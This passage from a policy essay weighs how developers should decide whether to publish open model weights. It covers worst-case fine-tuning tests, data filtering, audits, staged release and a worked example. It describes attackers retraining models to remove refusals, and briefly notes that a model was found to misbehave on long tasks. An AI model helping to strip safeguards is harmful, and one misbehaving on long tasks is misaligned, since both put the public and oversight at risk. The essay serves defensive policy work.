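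Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the model would add little risk, and OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release it. The study is the best precedent for a test of this kind, but because the release went ahead, it is no evidence that such a test can stop one. The researchers also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get from those. In the biology tests, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests and that the public cannot obtain. That comparison is fair for judging whether gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High level, but it understates how much the release adds to what attackers already have.

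The researchers list other reasons why they may have missed the worst case. They had fairly little specialised training data and gave the model only simple tools. An attacker might also do better by training the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed. Most importantly, the weights stay public while attackers' methods improve, so a test from August 2025 becomes a less reliable guide each year to what someone could do with gpt-oss. A margin can cover some of this, but nobody knows how large it should be.

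The study also relied on o3 being stronger and OpenAI considering it safe enough. An open-weight developer whose model rivals a closed one that its owner restricts has no such model to compare against. Wallace and colleagues expected this situation to arise, and warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued. They also advised developers to consider absolute risk, in case a series of small steps took open models to a dangerous level.

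Meta already promises to train a copy of a frontier model to be more capable before it publishes the model's weights. But its framework lacks a score for the copy, a description of the attacker and a commitment to publish the result. The cost of the retraining is modest for a company that can train a frontier model. Small developers might lack the staff to run this test, and the dangerous copy needs good security, so a public institute might be better placed to run it for them.

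### Leaving dangerous material out

If a company expects a retrained copy to fail, it can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous skill by filtering the training data. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available and report that it does not worsen performance on unrelated tasks. The best measured result is the tenfold gain in resistance to relearning described near the beginning. Removing knowledge after training seems to work much worse. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget.

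OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. For gpt-oss, it removed text on dangerous topics and roughly halved several collections of biology data. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and compared the two. If halving the data had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology, but the two scored about the same.

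This doesn't contradict the tenfold result. Halving a collection probably leaves most of its subjects in place, and a model may not need every textbook on a subject to learn it. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. Wallace and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because if twice as much general biology data made no visible difference, attackers may gain little by adding such data back. Attackers could still gain from the documents that OpenAI removed entirely, which the comparison did not test.

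Filtering has three further limits. An attacker can give the model the missing documents while using it, so testers should do the same with the retrained copy. Researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so they can't be sure what to remove. Finally, a company has to choose its filters before pre-training, perhaps months before it can test for the danger, and if it chooses badly it has to train the model again.

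The main objection is that honest users would lose useful capabilities. A vaccine researcher running a private model in her own laboratory would get one that knows less about dangerous viruses. A company might also have to train two versions, one to publish and one to sell as a hosted service. Tse and colleagues mention research on training certain abilities into separate parts of a model, which the developer could leave out of the published copy. That would solve both problems, but researchers have shown it only on a small scale.

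### A second signature

The executive who runs a company's AI laboratory usually also decides whether its models are safe to release, as at Meta. Other high-risk industries separate the two jobs. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve companies' frameworks for a senior risk officer, an internal audit team and outside auditors. Only Anthropic described something like a dedicated risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argued for internal audit teams before any company had published a framework.

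In a strong version of this proposal, the risk officer reports to the board, has no product targets and can refuse a release. Internal auditors check whether staff ran the tests the framework requires, and outside evaluators repeat the most important ones. Tse and colleagues say that audits of open-weight models need full access to the weights, because attackers will have it too.

An open-weight developer has much less reason to resist outside audits to protect its secrets, as companies often do, because it plans to release the weights to everyone within weeks. It still has to protect its training data and methods, and stop the weights leaking before the audit is finished, but an auditor needs to see little else that won't become public.

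*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* proposes requiring companies to tell approved government bodies what their models can do both with and without safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. It found that companies rarely test both versions. For open weights, the result without safeguards matters more.

An auditor can only check a company against its own rules. Under the 2025 framework, an auditor could have confirmed that Meta's leaders had discussed whether the uplift was "significant", but not that they had answered correctly. Audits therefore add little until a company has written measurable limits. Independent oversight is also hard to arrange, because the company pays its auditors and employs its risk officer, and few people outside the laboratories know how to do the tests.

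The law gives companies little reason to take a second signature seriously. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Meta may spend more than that on AI infrastructure every four minutes this year. Stelling and colleagues also say it is unclear what would count as a violation.

### Opening access in stages

Tse and colleagues describe how a company can release a model in stages. Vetted security testers and auditors can use it first, followed by customers on the company's servers, then approved people who may download the weights, and finally everyone. Each stage provides evidence before the next one begins, and the company can turn back until someone outside has the weights.

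Z.AI released GLM-5.3 under a shorter version of this plan but published no conditions for the stages. Without conditions, a staged release only sets dates, whereas a company could, for example, commit to publishing the weights only if three months of hosted use pass without a serious incident and an outside team fails to push a retrained copy past the limit.

The hosted stage can show that a model misbehaves on long tasks, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. It provides almost no evidence of what people will do with a copy that no longer refuses, because they can't retrain the model while the company holds it. A company has to get that evidence from a retrained copy, since a few uneventful months on a server could give it false confidence about misuse.

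The approved-download stage is also fragile because it ends for everyone if a single approved user posts the weights online or has them stolen. Tse and colleagues want the websites that host models to check users' identities and watch for misuse, but they cite evidence that restrictions on a model often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy.

Staged access is also unfair to people who aren't on the list. Hugging Face needed an unrestricted model in July 2026 with little warning, and a hospital under attack can't wait three months for access. A company could make this less unfair by letting defenders apply quickly and by setting a date by which it must publish the weights or explain why not, but every month of delay would still leave some defenders with a weaker tool.

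### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and wants to publish its weights. The company is considering the danger that a small group with little training might use Heron to carry out complex biological work. Assume that testers know the group's exact chance of success, which they never would in practice.

| Test result | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of success without AI | 1% |
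| Chance with the best models people can already download | 4% |
| Chance with a retrained copy of Heron | 5% |
| Plain dangerous requests that Heron refuses | 90% |
| Disguised dangerous requests that Heron refuses | 55% |
| Plain dangerous requests that the retrained copy refuses | 2% |

The company first applies Meta's 2025 framework. Heron has all the enabling capabilities, so it gets closer testing. The control group in the uplift study can use existing AI models, so the study finds that Heron raises the success rate from 4% to 5%. Only a fifth of the successes depend on Heron, so it is hardly "an essential controlling factor" and isn't Critical. The leadership decides whether one percentage point is "significant uplift", but few leaders would say it is. Heron is Moderate, and the company can publish the weights.

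Under the 2026 framework, Heron's rating depends on whether it could be a material factor in the scenario. It is probably High before safeguards, because it could take the group from 1% to 5% and Meta rated Muse Spark High even though a similarly helpful model was already available. On the loose reading of the rules, Heron's refusal rates of 90% and 55% exceed Meta's example minimums of 80% and 40%, so the risk falls to Moderate and the company can publish the weights. On the strict reading, the safeguards must survive retraining, and the weights stay private because a retrained copy refuses only 2% of requests.

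The combined design uses a limit that the company published before training. A retrained copy of the model may raise the chance of success by no more than 2 percentage points above the 1% chance without AI, and the company must act at 1.5 points to allow for errors. Heron raises it by 4 points. Refusal rates on the original model don't affect the decision, and a risk officer outside the product team must confirm the result. The company may offer Heron on its servers if its monitoring works, but it can't publish the weights.

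| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron is compared with | Existing models, 4% | Mainly a world without AI, 1% | A world without AI, 1% |
| Counted increase | 1 point | Up to 4 points | 4 points |
| Result before safeguards | Moderate | High | Over the limit |
| Test of the safeguards | None needed | Refusal rates, or retraining | Retraining |
| Final decision | Leadership team | Chief AI Officer | Company and independent risk officer |
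| May the company publish the weights? | Yes | Yes on the loose reading, no on the strict one | No |

If Heron were the first model of its kind, the chance of success without it would be 1% instead of 4%. Heron itself would be the same, but under the 2025 framework four-fifths of the successes would depend on it, so it would almost certainly be High and might be Critical. The results under the other two sets of rules would not change.

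The company can fairly complain that the combined design is too harsh in the original case. Attackers already have a 4% chance, so withholding Heron prevents only one percentage point of risk and denies everyone its benefits. If the design used the company's own running total instead of the fixed baseline, Heron would count as 1 point and pass, assuming the company had published nothing dangerous before. A successor that added another point would bring the total to 2 and fail. People who want to stop risk from rising across the whole industry will prefer the fixed baseline, while those who think each company should answer only for its own contribution will prefer the running total.

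Suppose the company had also trained a version on filtered data, and a retrained copy of it gave the group only a 2% chance. The 2025 framework permits releasing this version because it is weaker than existing models. The 2026 framework probably does too, although Meta has never said whether a rise from 1% to 2% would be "material". Because the increase is 1 percentage point, the combined design also allows release, but in stages. So even the strictest rules let the company publish an open model, as long as it decided early enough to build one that could pass.

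### What a developer can do alone

Any developer could publish a numerical limit before its next training run. Meta could set a threshold score for the retrained copy it already promises to make, and MiniMax or Mistral could include such a test in a first framework. Developers can choose their own training data, keep a running total of their own releases, and give a risk officer the power to block a release. They can also delay releasing their weights and say in advance what they are waiting to learn. None of this requires a rival's consent, although a company that withholds a model may lose customers to one that doesn't.

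One company could adopt a fixed baseline but would struggle to keep to it. If its rivals go on publishing, it has to give up more and more releases, and doing so prevents less harm over time. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a weaker commitment, in which each developer keeps its standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and shares enough information about its safeguards for others to do the same. That might prevent a sudden collapse in standards, but the least careful developers would still influence them.

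A shared total needs an agreement among companies or a law, and someone to keep the count. An individual developer can hire an auditor, but it can't create a common standard for audits or train enough auditors. Public testing needs a willing government. The Trump administration has said that open-weight models will not go through its voluntary tests, so an American developer that wants a public body to check its retrained copy may have to ask one in another country. Only the hosting websites can remove a stripped copy from their pages, and removing it makes it harder to find but does not delete the copies people already have.
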